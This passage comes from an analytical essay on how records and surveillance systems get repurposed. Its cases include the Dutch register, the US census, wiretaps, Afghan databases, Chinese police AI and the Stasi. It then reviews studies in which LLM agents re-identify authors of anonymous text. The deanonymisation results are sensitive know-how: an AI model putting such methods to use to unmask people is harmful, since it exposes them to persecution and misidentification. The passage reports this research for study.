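The identity card, which every resident had to carry from 1941, made hiding harder. A forged card might satisfy a policeman in the street but fail when somebody compared it with the register, so a resistance group that produced forgeries attacked the Amsterdam registry on 27 March 1943. According to the Anne Frank House's *The Resistance attacks the population register of Amsterdam*, nine members dressed as police officers overpowered the guards, emptied the filing cabinets onto the floor, poured fuel over the papers and set off explosives.

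The attack completely destroyed only 15% of the data, but the resulting disorder kept the archive unusable for a long time and let civil servants in touch with the resistance slip false entries into it. A digital register with a copy in another city would have prevented both. An informer betrayed the group, and that July, a year after the deportations began, the Germans shot almost all of the attackers and their helpers.

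A second set of files, in The Hague, held a photograph and signature for every identity card. According to the Anne Frank House, the Dutch government in exile was slow to grasp the danger, but six British bombers eventually destroyed the building that held the files, at the urging of the resistance. The raid, which Tammes dates to April 1944, killed 59 employees, including some who had been secretly altering documents to sabotage the checks.

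After the war, the Dutch authorities removed religion from the register and the census, and in 1946 they told municipalities to send in the cards marked "J" for destruction. They kept the register itself and, as Seltzer and Anderson report, deliberately left it decentralised. Removing the most dangerous field placed little burden on administration, but it came five years too late to protect the people whom the field had exposed.

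### The US census and Japanese Americans

The United States counts its population every ten years, mainly to divide up seats in Congress. The 1940 census recorded each person's race, and the law at the time barred the Census Bureau from releasing anything that would identify an individual. Two days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, the Bureau published the first of several special reports on people of Japanese ancestry.

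These reports contained totals without names, but the totals soon covered very small areas. According to Seltzer and Anderson, the Bureau gave figures for individual census tracts to the military in January 1942, sent one of its most senior technical staff to San Francisco in late February to help with the removal, and supplied maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block.

Block-level counts were enough to locate people without their names. In a hypothetical example, if a map showed 90 Japanese American residents on one block and none on the next five, soldiers would know where to look. Kenneth Prewitt, who headed the Bureau from 1998 to 2001, says in LAist's *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible* that the figures revealed nobody's identity but showed the authorities which blocks had many Japanese Americans.

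In 2001 Seltzer and Anderson still had no definitive evidence that the Census Bureau had also released individual records. The Bureau denied doing so and had no record of it. Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* describes how the two researchers then found copies of the correspondence in the files of the Commerce Department's chief clerk, who handled other agencies' requests for census data. In August 1943 the Secret Service had asked for a list of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, to help it investigate reported threats to the president. The Bureau delivered the list in seven days, according to an account by Fordham University, where Seltzer worked. The New York Sun's *Census Bureau Aided Internment Of Japanese, Researchers Say* reported that the list had 76 people on it. The researchers said that the Bureau had also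 given the FBI information about other people.

The disclosure was legal. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported that Congress had passed the Second War Powers Act in March 1942, which let the Bureau share census data for use in the conduct of the war, and that the Bureau had helped lobby for it. Even before the bill reached Congress, the Bureau's director had told defence officials that he was willing to ignore the confidentiality law. The provision expired in 1947. People had answered the census under a promise of confidentiality, and they could not withdraw their answers when Congress suspended that promise less than two years later.

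The government would very probably have interned Japanese Americans even without the census. President Roosevelt authorised the removal in February 1942, and the army then posted notices ordering families to report to local stations. About 120,000 people ended up in camps. The census block maps saved the army time and guesswork by showing how many people to expect and where. The 1943 list came too late to play a part in the removal from the West Coast, but it shows that the Census Bureau handed over names once the law allowed it.

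History News Network's *In 1943, Census released Japanese Americans' individual data* notes that the Census Bureau apologised in 2000 for its role in sharing the totals. It took 64 years to confirm that the Bureau had also released names, and this was possible only because another department had kept its copies.

### Wiretap access built into telephone networks

Wiretap systems raise a different problem from registers because whoever takes control of them gains an ability to listen. In the United States, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 requires telephone companies to be able to isolate one customer's calls and deliver them to an agency with a court order or other lawful authority. The FBI had feared that digital exchanges and mobile phones would defeat its older wiretapping methods. Only an employee of the carrier may activate the tap. In 2005, the Federal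 Communications Commission (FCC) extended the requirement to broadband and many internet telephone services.

Greece was not subject to CALEA, but manufacturers sell similar exchanges worldwide, often with interception functions included. *The Athens Affair* (Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis, 2007) reconstructs how intruders exploited those functions at Vodafone Greece. Starting around the Athens Olympics in August 2004, they listened to more than 100 mobile phones, including those of the prime minister and several senior ministers. They had secretly activated wiretapping software that the supplier, Ericsson, had included in an upgrade.

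Vodafone's equipment could intercept calls, but the company hadn't bought the separate system its staff would have used to order and review lawful taps, so it lacked the records that might have exposed misuse. It discovered the intrusion in March 2005 only because the intruders' software had disrupted some text messages. The company removed the software at once, losing the best chance of tracing the intruders, and no court has convicted anyone.

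If the exchanges had contained no interception functions, the intruders would have had to build their own inside unfamiliar equipment, which is much harder. The Greek case is therefore fairly strong evidence that others can use access built for the police. It does not show how often this happens, because the Athens taps were discovered through a fault in the intruders' work, and taps by more careful intruders might never have been found.

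The second case is much larger, but it is harder to say how much the built-in access contributed. In autumn 2024 the US press reported that hackers linked to China, whom investigators call Salt Typhoon, had broken into several American telephone companies. That November, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency confirmed that the intruders had stolen customers' call records, obtained the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information that was subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement. China denies involvement.

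That last item is the most relevant to CALEA. A foreign intelligence service can use a list of a government's wiretap targets to learn which of its own agents are under suspicion. But the joint statement did not describe the wiretap systems as the hackers' point of entry. Companies also keep call records for billing, so Salt Typhoon could probably have taken those records even without CALEA. It might have learned less about police targets, although any government must keep some record of whose phones it taps.

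Officials' assessment of the campaign's scale grew over the following year. In August 2025 agencies from the United States and a dozen other countries warned that stolen telecommunications data could let Chinese intelligence services track their targets' communications and movements around the world. The FBI said the campaign had affected at least 200 American organisations and reached 80 countries. In January 2025 the FCC had ruled that CALEA already obliged carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access. A new majority withdrew that ruling in November, though carriers are still required to provide access to the police.

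### Databases left behind in Afghanistan

For years in Afghanistan, soldiers from the United States and its allies used portable devices to record people's fingerprints, irises and faces, partly to identify insurgents. The Afghan government had its own biometric systems, as well as a payroll database for the army and police, introduced in 2016 to stop commanders from drawing wages for soldiers who didn't exist. This purpose was reasonable, since the payroll was losing large sums because of weak identity checks.

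In *This is the real story of the Afghan biometric databases abandoned to the Taliban*, Eileen Guo and Hikmat Noori (2021) reported that the payroll system held about half a million records, each with at least 40 fields. Besides rank and service history, a record named the recruit's father and grandfather and the tribal elders who had vouched for him. Someone who worked on the system knew of no policy for deleting data, even if the Taliban took over. Once the system had established a soldier's identity, it did not need any of the family details to pay him.

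Soon after the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, journalists reported that the group had seized some of the portable devices. Many people feared that fighters could now scan a stranger and learn that he had worked for the Americans. But a captured device doesn't necessarily give access to the central database, and the main American one was in the United States. The Afghan government's own databases were the greater danger, because the Taliban inherited the ministries that ran them.

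Evidence that the Taliban used biometric data to find people is weaker than the fears about it suggest. Human Rights Watch's *"No Forgiveness for People Like You"* (2021) documented the killing or disappearance of 47 former members of the security forces in four provinces, and found that the Taliban had used employment records left by the former government to identify people. It did not show that biometric matching led to those deaths. In 2022 the organisation reported that a former commander said his Taliban captors took his fingerprints and scanned his irises. His account is evidence that they had working equipment and wanted to use it, but it doesn't establish which database they searched or whether they found a match. Afghan media had already reported in 2016 that Taliban fighters near Kunduz stopped buses and checked passengers with a fingerprint reader.

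Here too the new rulers could get much of what they wanted without the databases. The Taliban told former soldiers to register for letters guaranteeing their safety, and Human Rights Watch found that fighters used those screenings to detain people. In a small town, the neighbours also know who served. The databases would matter more for finding someone who had moved to a large city and changed his name, because his fingerprints could still identify him. The number of such people the Taliban have found this way is unknown, and few witnesses are in a position to count them.

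### What cases can and cannot establish

These cases show that records and wiretap systems can be put to new uses, and how this happens. The Dutch authorities built an efficient register, and an occupier took charge of the officials who ran it. The Census Bureau kept the same data and staff while Congress changed the rules. At Vodafone Greece, outsiders used a function that the company itself was not using. Each case also suggests where a safeguard would have been needed. A ban on selling data, for example, would not have prevented any of them.

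Historical cases cannot show how often these systems are misused, because people choose cases in which something went wrong. Seltzer and Anderson list ten cases of misuse or attempted misuse, including Rwanda, where the organisers of the 1994 genocide used a colonial-era register that recorded ethnicity. Six of the ten are from the Holocaust, so they are hardly independent of one another. The list would look the same whether governments had misused half of all population registers or one in a hundred. Seltzer and Anderson caution that the twentieth-century cases studied so far may not be representative.

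The missing comparison group is registers that were never used against the people in them. Sweden has given its residents personal identity numbers since 1947, and Norway and Denmark introduced theirs in the 1960s. These states run some of the most complete registers in the world, and no government has used one for mass persecution. In 2013, however, *Dagens Nyheter* revealed that police in southern Sweden had kept an illegal list of several thousand Roma, in a file separate from the population register. The comparison group would also include registers that a government abolished early, such as Britain's national identity register. If the question were how much harm records do, rather than how often their purpose changes, systems built for repression from the start, such as the files of East Germany's Stasi, would belong in the comparison too.

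A register can go decades without a catastrophe and still carry a serious risk. Suppose that five Nordic countries have each kept a modern register for 60 years, which makes 300 register-years without a catastrophe. If the true chance of one were 1% a year for each register, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in that time. Over fifty years, a 1% annual chance adds up to almost 40%. This calculation also treats each year as a separate trial, but all five countries were stable democracies throughout and no foreign army occupied them. We can learn a lot from their experience about registers in peaceful, well-governed countries, but very little about what an occupier would do with one.

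Misuse looks typical if we study only notorious cases, but a count of documented cases understates it because some abuses never come to light. The Athens taps and the 1943 census list were exposed by accident, which suggests that other abuses remain hidden.

A better study would cover all registers, or all those in countries that later fell to a dictator or an invader, and compare what happened to people in places with more and less complete records. Tammes came close by including territories where nobody registered Jews, and his result was less dramatic than the usual story of the Dutch register. For newer systems, Kennis Openbaar Bestuur's *Population registers in different countries* (2019), a study for the Dutch government, could be a starting point. It covers every EU member state and several other countries, and compares what their registers contain and how far they use a personal number.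 Researchers would still have to add each country's history of misuse, and include the countries that have none.

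## Statistical studies of surveillance and its lasting effects

It is hard to measure the effects of surveillance by comparing places with more and less of it, because governments use more surveillance where they expect trouble. A simple comparison of Chinese cities might show more unrest where there is more face recognition, even if the technology prevents protests. Economists therefore look for differences in surveillance that arose for unrelated reasons, such as the weather or the position of an administrative border. They have done this for face recognition in China in the 2010s and for informers in East Germany in the 1980s.

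### Police AI and unrest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested two claims: that face recognition helps the Chinese government control unrest, and that the government's purchases help the firms that make it. They combined three sets of records:

- Unrest: 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, from GDELT's database of news reports.
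- Purchases: almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, including 28,023 between public security bodies, such as the police, and face-recognition firms. One police department's contract, from 2018, was for a system covering at least 30 million people.
- Firms: the software that 7,837 face-recognition firms registered with a government ministry, and 176 export deals.

The researchers first tested whether unrest leads the police to buy more AI by comparing prefectures, the level of government below the province, in each quarter of the year. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more face-recognition AI in the next quarter, as well as more high-resolution cameras. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it. A year after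 buying AI, police departments hired fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

Something else could still have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather as an instrument, a variable that changes the supposed cause and affects the outcome only through it. Suppose two prefectures are equally prone to unrest on the same day, but heavy rain keeps people at home in one while people protest in the other. If police in the dry prefecture buy more AI the following quarter, the protest is the likely reason, because dry weather alone gives them no reason to buy face recognition.

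In practice, the method used an algorithm to search 18 weather measures for the combinations that best predicted unrest. Weather alone predicted it poorly, so most of the strongest predictors combined local weather with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. The resulting estimate was 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, larger than the simple estimate. But the algorithm splits the data at random, and the median estimate over 100 different splits was only 0.24, so the direction of this effect is more certain than its size.

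Beraja and colleagues then tested whether the technology reduces unrest by comparing the effect of the same weather in places where the police had already accumulated different amounts of AI. Comparing later unrest across prefectures would have been misleading, because prefectures with more unrest buy more AI. One standard deviation more police AI reduced the effect of weather that favours unrest by about a quarter, so weather that would otherwise have brought 20 extra incidents would bring about 15. Where police had built up both AI and high-resolution cameras, the reduction was more than half, but cameras alone had no such effect.

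This evidence fits the argument that existing cameras become more valuable when their footage is easier to interpret. It doesn't directly show what happens when a city adds new software to old cameras, because Chinese police often bought new cameras and software after the same unrest.

There are several reasons for caution about the finding that AI suppresses unrest:

- The weather is close to random, but the amount of AI a prefecture owns is not. Prefectures with a lot of police AI might also have had better-organised police. As a check, Beraja and colleagues looked at AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, and found no clear effect on unrest. This check is weaker than it looks. A rough calculation that treats the two estimates as independent puts them only about one and a half standard errors apart, a gap that could easily arise by chance.
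- In average weather, police AI made almost no difference to unrest. The study found smaller outbreaks when conditions favoured them, which is not the same as a general calm.
- The data count unrest that reached the news. If police with more AI were also better at keeping protests out of the news, the results would look the same. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, and that they found similar results for more and less politically sensitive events.

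### What police contracts did for the firms

The other half of the study was about the companies. Beraja and colleagues called a contract politically motivated if a public security agency signed it in a prefecture where unrest had been above the median in the previous quarter. They inferred the motive from this timing, since the contracts don't state one. They followed each firm's software output before and after its first such contract.

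Two years after winning a contract, firms had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, a rise of 48.6%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers, such as shops, and about a third were for governments. The firms had not been growing unusually fast before they won the contracts.

Besides money, a police contract can give a firm access to data that no private company could easily collect. Using data for one purpose doesn't use it up, so faces from street cameras can help train a product for shops as well as one for the police. *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State*, an earlier paper on Chinese AI firms by three of the same economists, found that government data obtained through contracts helped firms develop commercial products. Consistent with this, firms in the later study also began to produce more software for storing and managing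 large amounts of data. A government's choices about what to record can therefore affect which companies succeed, as well as what its own agencies can do.

Firms that win police contracts during unrest might already have good political connections. To test this, Beraja and colleagues compared them with firms whose first contract came from another public body in an equally restless prefecture. In the simplest comparison, the police contractors produced about ten more products. After adjusting for firm size and contract value, the difference fell to four, which could be due to chance. This adjustment may go too far, because a large contract is one way the police help a firm. When the researchers used the weather to predict unrest and made the same adjustment, they again found a difference of four, with a smaller margin of error. The benefit to firms is probably real, but the 48.6% figure is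 less precise than it looks.

Politically motivated contracts also roughly tripled the likelihood that a firm would start exporting, but only about 1% of the firms that won such a contract exported anything between 2014 and 2021. When the study came out, it had only anecdotal evidence that Chinese surveillance AI was reaching other autocracies.

The number of products is also a poor measure of their quality. Beraja and colleagues describe the products as mostly small inventions. The software they used to sort products by intended customer was right only about 72% of the time, so the split between commercial and government products is approximate.

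### Whether the loop reinforces itself

Together, these results describe a loop in which unrest leads the police to buy face recognition, which dampens later unrest and strengthens the government. The firms use the money and data from the contracts to develop more products, and better products give the police a reason to buy again. This is a form of increasing returns. The plate-reader networks gained from each force that joined, but here the technology itself improves because the government buys it.

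The study measured parts of this loop separately but did not test the whole loop. In particular, it didn't test whether the firms' new software made the police more effective or led them to buy more. But if unrest prompts purchases and AI reduces unrest, the police should eventually have less reason to buy. The loop continues only if they also buy for other reasons, such as better products or fear of future protests.

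Beraja and colleagues say that the loop could sustain both the regime and innovation, but that this isn't inevitable because autocracies also discourage innovation, for example when entrepreneurs fear that the state will seize their companies. They say they are not claiming that China's political stability comes mainly from AI, or that its AI innovation comes mainly from repression. They also don't think such loops are unique to autocracies, and give the example of DARPA, the US military research agency whose work led to the internet.

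The Chinese contracts in the study end in 2019, so it covers face recognition before 2020 and not current AI. The loop could be stronger now, because software that answers typed questions about video gives the police far more uses for the same cameras. It could also be weaker if a general model trained on other data can do the job, because a firm would then need police footage less and a police contract would give it less of an advantage over its rivals.

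### From benefits for everyone to arrests of a few

Surveillance may also lead a government to spend less on keeping people content. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) starts from the problem that dictators don't know who opposes them. Suppose a town has 100,000 residents, of whom 200 would organise a revolt. If the government can't identify the 200, it might keep the town content by giving every resident a benefit worth 100 yuan, at a total cost of 10 million yuan. If surveillance identifies them, the government can arrest them and cancel the benefit, which also hurts residents who would never have protested.

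Xu's theory therefore predicts that, as digital surveillance improves, governments will arrest or harass more individuals and spend less on benefits for everyone. Xu tested this with a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in places where surveillance arrived with the change over the same period in places where it did not. The design assumes that both sets of places would otherwise have changed in the same way. If a government installed surveillance first where it was already planning arrests, the method would exaggerate the effect.

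*How Authoritarianism Transforms*, an article on how to study digital dictatorships, reports Xu's finding that more digital surveillance led to more targeted repression, which made it cheaper for the dictator to buy support. If this is right, surveillance could become harder to remove, because a government that had cut benefits when it could identify its opponents would have to restore those benefits or risk discontent it could no longer see. This switching cost would exist even if the cameras were easy to turn off.

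However, arrests are an incomplete measure of repression. Steinert (2022) linked greater infiltration by spies to a systematic shift towards silent forms of repression. A secret police force that knows enough about someone may block a promotion or spread a rumour instead of arresting them. In that case, better surveillance could make repression less visible even as more people suffer from it.

### Stasi informers and their neighbours

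The Chinese studies examine surveillance while it is running. Its lasting effects can be studied in East Germany, where the surveillance system collapsed with the state in 1989 and 1990. In the 1980s the secret police, the Stasi, had about 85,000 employees and 142,000 informers. The informers kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on colleagues, neighbours and friends.

Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, studied how Stasi spying affected people's later lives. They knew how many informers worked in most counties, but the Stasi had not distributed informers at random. In a simple comparison, people from counties with more informers were slightly more trusting of strangers, possibly because the Stasi recruited more informers where people were already more active in public life.

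To separate cause from correlation, Lichter and colleagues compared neighbouring East German counties on either side of a district border. Districts carried out decisions from Berlin and had no power to make laws, but the Stasi's district offices had a lot of freedom in how they spied. Two neighbouring counties could therefore have similar histories and the same laws but different numbers of informers.

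One county might still have had more informers for some local reason, such as a history of protest. Lichter and colleagues therefore used the density of informers in the rest of each county's district as an instrument. This isolates the part of the difference that came from the district office's general approach. They also found that the number of informers was unrelated to differences between neighbouring counties in turnout, unemployment or religion in the 1920s and 1930s.

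The data on people came from a survey that has followed the same East Germans since June 1990. Lichter and colleagues classified respondents by where they had lived in 1989, even if they later moved. The table shows the outcomes associated with one standard deviation more informers, or about 70 extra informers in a county of 50,000 people. The average county of that size had about 190.

| Outcome after reunification | Simple comparison of all counties | Border comparison with the instrument |
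|---|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.07 standard deviations higher | 0.10 standard deviations lower |
| Political interest | 0.09 standard deviations lower | 0.26 standard deviations lower |
| Political engagement | 0.05 standard deviations higher | 0.18 standard deviations lower |
| Share of time unemployed | 0.5 percentage points higher (could be chance) | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Monthly income | about 4% lower | about 5% lower, or 84 euros |

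For trust and political engagement, the better comparison gives the opposite result. The effect on trust is small, but the survey measured it in 2003 and 2008, 13 and 18 years after reunification. The average income loss from 1991 to 2010 is about the loss expected from 0.6 fewer years of schooling.

Political interest was already lower in heavily spied-on counties just after reunification, while the effects on income and unemployment appeared in the mid-1990s. Turnout was also lower in the 1990 elections, two years before people could ask to see their Stasi files, so the damage doesn't seem to come from people discovering later how much the Stasi had spied on them. The effects faded somewhat during the 2000s and were smaller for people born in 1974 or later, who had spent only part of their childhood under the regime.

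These estimates compare places with more and fewer informers. They can't measure the total effect of the Stasi, because every county had some informers and nobody can say what East Germans would have been like without any. The analysis also covered only 14 districts, which makes it harder to rule out chance. An effect on self-employment, for example, became less certain under stricter tests.

It is also unclear why people earned less. Lichter and colleagues argue that spying reduced trust, which led people to invest less in education. But they also note that the East German authorities kept suspected opponents out of university and blocked their careers, so some of the lost income may have resulted from direct punishment rather than distrust.

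These figures come from a discussion paper. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021) used the same design in the journal version and again reached the main finding, persistently lower trust. An independent group of economists found that Stasi surveillance had negative effects on personality traits, but they relied on simple correlations, which could mislead according to the border study.

### Effects that outlast the system

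The Stasi study illustrates that a government can remove a surveillance system without undoing its effects. East Germany's informers stopped reporting in 1990, but people who had lived among more of them were still less trusting in 2008. This is path dependence in the weak sense rather than lock-in, because the surveillance ended and its effects were fading.

These lasting effects change the earlier calculation of what reversibility is worth. Suppose that running either the permanent or the reversible system also does lasting harm of 10, which dismantling the system wouldn't undo. The choice between the two stays the same, because both lose equally, but the case for building neither gets stronger. The permanent system is now worse than building nothing once the chance of abuse passes about 9%, instead of 18%.

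Cameras might do less of this kind of damage than informers, because a camera on a lamp post gives nobody a reason to distrust a neighbour. An informer could be a friend, so people had reason to be careful with everyone they knew. Cameras are also easier to ignore. Guo and Kostka, in *Knowing Is Disturbing*, point out that authoritarian governments largely conceal how intrusive and repressive their digital control is, and that propaganda makes it seem normal. They ran a survey experiment on how people react when they learn about it. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, ran two experiments with over 2,000 people to test whether reactions to digital control in China depend on knowing that the state intends to control people. The experiments covered four increasingly intrusive forms of it, including cameras in public places.

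Such experiments can measure how people feel on the day of the survey. To find out whether digital surveillance also reduces trust 15 years later, researchers would need a study like the one on the Stasi, in a country that had used digital surveillance heavily and then stopped.

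## Experiments on what newer AI extracts from existing data

Retrospective analysis is easier to test than the social effects of surveillance, because researchers can run a newer model on existing data and count what it finds. Most such experiments test whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI that powers chatbots, can identify the person behind an anonymous text. The results help show whether data that looked harmless when collected become revealing as models improve.

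### From film ratings to ordinary text

In 2006 the film rental company Netflix published the ratings of 500,000 subscribers, without their names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that anyone who knew a little about a subscriber could easily find that person's record. This was possible because very few subscribers had rated the same three obscure films in the same fortnight. Narayanan and Shmatikov compared the ratings with public ones on the Internet Movie Database and found the Netflix records of known users, which suggested their political leanings.

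Their method needed structured tables of films, stars and dates, and couldn't use free text such as a forum argument about childcare. LLMs removed that restriction. In *Beyond Memorization* (2024, first released in 2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues had models infer attributes such as location, income and sex from real Reddit profiles. The best result was 85% accuracy for a model's first guess and 95% for its first three. A few attributes combined can identify a person. Latanya Sweeney had shown years earlier that the combination of postcode, date of birth and sex is unique for about 87% of Americans.

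### Matching accounts to people

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested the full process of identifying a person from their text. The correct matches for truly anonymous accounts are unknown, so the researchers created test cases with known matches in two ways. They took people who had linked their own accounts, such as users of the technology forum Hacker News who gave their LinkedIn page, and had an LLM remove names, links and handles. They also split individual Reddit users' histories in two and treated the halves as separate accounts.

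In the open-web tests, an LLM agent (a model that can run searches and act on the results) received a description of an account's owner and had to find the person online. Of 338 Hacker News users, it named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and offered no name for nearly all the others. It did less well on two small Reddit samples, correctly naming 13 of 25 academics and 9 of 36 people from a careers forum. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

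Lermen and colleagues also ran the agent on interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had published in redacted form. These scientists were actually anonymous, so the researchers had no list of correct names to check against. The agent proposed names for 11 of 33 scientists. The researchers checked them by hand and judged nine of the names correct.

In the two-database tests, the method had to match a profile from one collection to the same person in another, or give no answer. LLMs condensed each person's posts into a short profile, a search found similar candidates, and LLMs compared those candidates and rated each proposed match. Precision is the share of proposed matches that are right, and recall is the share of people with a match in the other collection whom the method correctly finds. Requiring more confidence in a match raises precision and lowers recall.

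| Test | People sought | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision | Older method's recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | 987 | about 89,000 | 54% | 45% | 0.1% |
| Reddit film comments in one forum to those in five others | 9,781 | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Reddit histories before and after a one-year gap | 5,000 | 10,000 | 67% | 38% | 0.2% |

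The study's best-known figure, 68% recall at 90% precision, comes from the LinkedIn test with the pool cut to 1,000 candidates. A separate analysis of the full pool found 55% recall at 90% precision and only 33% at 99%, so the results at the strictest precision are less certain than they appear in the table. The older method, adapted from the Netflix technique, scored close to zero throughout. Lermen and colleagues did not compare their method with software that recognises authors by writing style, which might have done better than the older method.

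If 10,000 accounts all have a match, the 68% figure means that the method names about 6,800 people correctly and about 760 wrongly, and gives no answer for the remaining 2,440. Someone who acted on all the names would have no easy way to tell which 760 were wrong.

The film test used only opinions about films, which explains its low scores. The method found more people when it had more data. At 90% precision, it found 3% of the people who had discussed one film in both places and 48% of those who had discussed ten or more. Each extra year of stored records therefore makes each person easier to pick out, as well as letting a search reach further back.

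### When most accounts have no match

A real attacker can't count on every account having a match. Suppose that only 100 of the 10,000 do, because the other 9,900 people aren't in the second database. The method would name about 68 of the 100 correctly and 8 wrongly. If it also proposed a name for 2% of the accounts without a match (an invented rate), that would add 198 false matches, and precision would fall from 90% to about 25%.

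The attacker can respond by accepting only the most confident matches. Lermen and colleagues estimated that a simpler version of their method would still find about 9% of the people with a match, at 90% precision, even if only one account in 10,000 had one. This estimate is uncertain because it depends on a very low error rate. In a million accounts, 100 would have a match. The method would find nine of them, and 90% precision would allow only one false match among the other 999,900 accounts. The researchers tested it on about 5,000 accounts without a match, far too few to measure an error rate of one in a million. Even if the method had proposed no names for those 5,000, the true rate could be as high as 0.06%, which would mean about 600 false matches alongside nine correct ones.

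Lermen and colleagues argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over from their test accounts to real ones, even if recall doesn't. They may be right, but when almost nobody in the pool has a match, the same rate per account means that a much larger share of the identifications are wrong. A police force would face this problem if it searched a million accounts for one anonymous critic.

### How much stronger models help

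*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested 15 configurations of AI models on the same 822 interviews. An LLM wrote the interviews from public web pages about real people who had hosted question-and-answer sessions on Reddit, so the correct answers were known. Most of the models could search the web.

The models named more speakers when they did more reasoning before answering. GPT-5 Mini named 25% with the least reasoning and 39% with a lot, while GPT-5.6 Terra, a stronger model, went from 39% to 48%. On 143 interviews that at least one model had already solved, GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, solved 42% and GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, solved 95%. Wen and Li call this a qualitative shift within roughly a year. But GPT-4.1 Mini was a small, cheap model even when it was released, so some of the gap probably reflects size rather than date.

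Model size is also an unreliable guide to how accurately a model infers attributes. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) found that larger models generally did better than smaller ones in the same family, but a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model beat a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, a summary for general readers, Lermen expects later models to do better at lower cost.

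The gains seem to have levelled off on this test. The five best configurations all scored between 47% and 48%, although they came from different companies and searched in different ways. When the right person appeared in the search results, the models named them 91% of the time, but no configuration got the right person into its results for more than 53% of the interviews. Success was apparently limited more by what could be found online than by the models' reasoning. An agency that has merged its own databases would depend less on web searches.

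Exposure also varied by profession. On average, the configurations confidently and correctly identified 51% of professors, whose publications anyone can look up, and 6% of actors.

Two of the five best configurations used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, so rules that a company builds into its own service don't apply to those users. Even where a rule applies, a model may still find the person's name and only leave it out of the answer. When Wen and Li instructed the models not to identify anyone, average success on the 143 interviews fell from 75% to 22%, but in 37% of the cases where a model named nobody, its searches had already turned up the right name.

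### Newer models on twenty-year-old data

*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could re-identify subscribers in the Netflix ratings data. An agent had to find one subscriber among 1,000 drawn at random, using a few of that person's ratings, with some scores off by a star and dates shifted by up to three weeks. With eight ratings, the 2008 method already found 98% or more of subscribers, which left little room for newer AI to improve. With only two, GPT-5 found 79% and the 2008 method 56–60%, so subscribers about whom little was known had lost some of their protection. But Claude 4.5 found only 53%, no better than the 2008 method, and the test used far fewer candidates than the 500,000 in the full file.

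Ko and colleagues also used search logs that the internet company AOL published in August 2006, with numbers in place of names. At the time, newspaper reporters traced one woman by hand from her searches. The researchers removed histories in which people had searched for themselves and chose 40 with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. An agent with web access produced 10 identities that the researchers could corroborate from public evidence. Because they picked promising histories, one in four is not a general rate. Still, the searches were nearly twenty years old, and some such histories include queries about illness, debt or family crises that people never meant to attach their names to.

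Models can also identify people without being asked. In another of their experiments, models received two tables of ten records each and an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Only one person appeared in both tables. Claude 4.5 pointed that person out in 70–80% of cases and GPT-5 in 0–25%. The small tables made the match easy, but the result suggests that an analyst could identify someone by accident.

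### The parallel with encrypted traffic

Governments already plan on the assumption that somebody will use future methods to read stored data. Much internet traffic relies on encryption that a large enough quantum computer could break, as the mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a machine that large, but an intelligence service can record traffic now and decrypt it later if one is built. US security agencies warned of this tactic, known as "harvest now, decrypt later", in 2023. In March 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to move their highest-priority systems to quantum-resistant encryption by 2031 and all systems by 2035. The United States had set its own target of 2035 in 2022.

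Deadlines for upgrading encryption can't wait until a computer can break it, because some secrets have to last longer than the encryption will. Suppose a hospital sends an encrypted file in 2026 that should stay private for 30 years, and a computer that can break the encryption arrives in 2040. Anyone who recorded the file can then read it 16 years too early. Upgrading the hospital's encryption in 2035 would protect later files but not the recorded one.

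As with encrypted messages, somebody can collect pseudonymous text now and analyse it later, and precautions the author takes in between won't protect what was already collected. But an encrypted message is hidden until someone breaks the key, which reveals its exact contents. A forum post is readable from the first day and gradually gets easier to connect to a name, though the match is a guess that may be wrong. Cryptographers also know which mathematical problems a quantum computer would solve, and the US standards institute published replacements in August 2024. Nobody can offer a comparable standard for making an interview untraceable by future models, or name a year by which people should have adopted one.

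### Old facts and new habits

Data lose some of their value with age. If 10% of people move house each year, a list of addresses is right for only about 35% of them after ten years. Current addresses matter a great deal to someone who wants to arrest the people listed, as the constant updating of the Dutch register showed. Age matters less for identifying who wrote something, because biographies include dates. A 2014 post about working in a shipyard still matches the 2014 entry in a CV. In the Reddit test, Lermen and colleagues removed a full year of comments between the two halves and still reached 67% recall. However, everyone in that test had been active for at least three years and had written at least 100 comments on each side of the gap. An occasional poster would be harder to match, and the web pages that could confirm an old identification also disappear over time.

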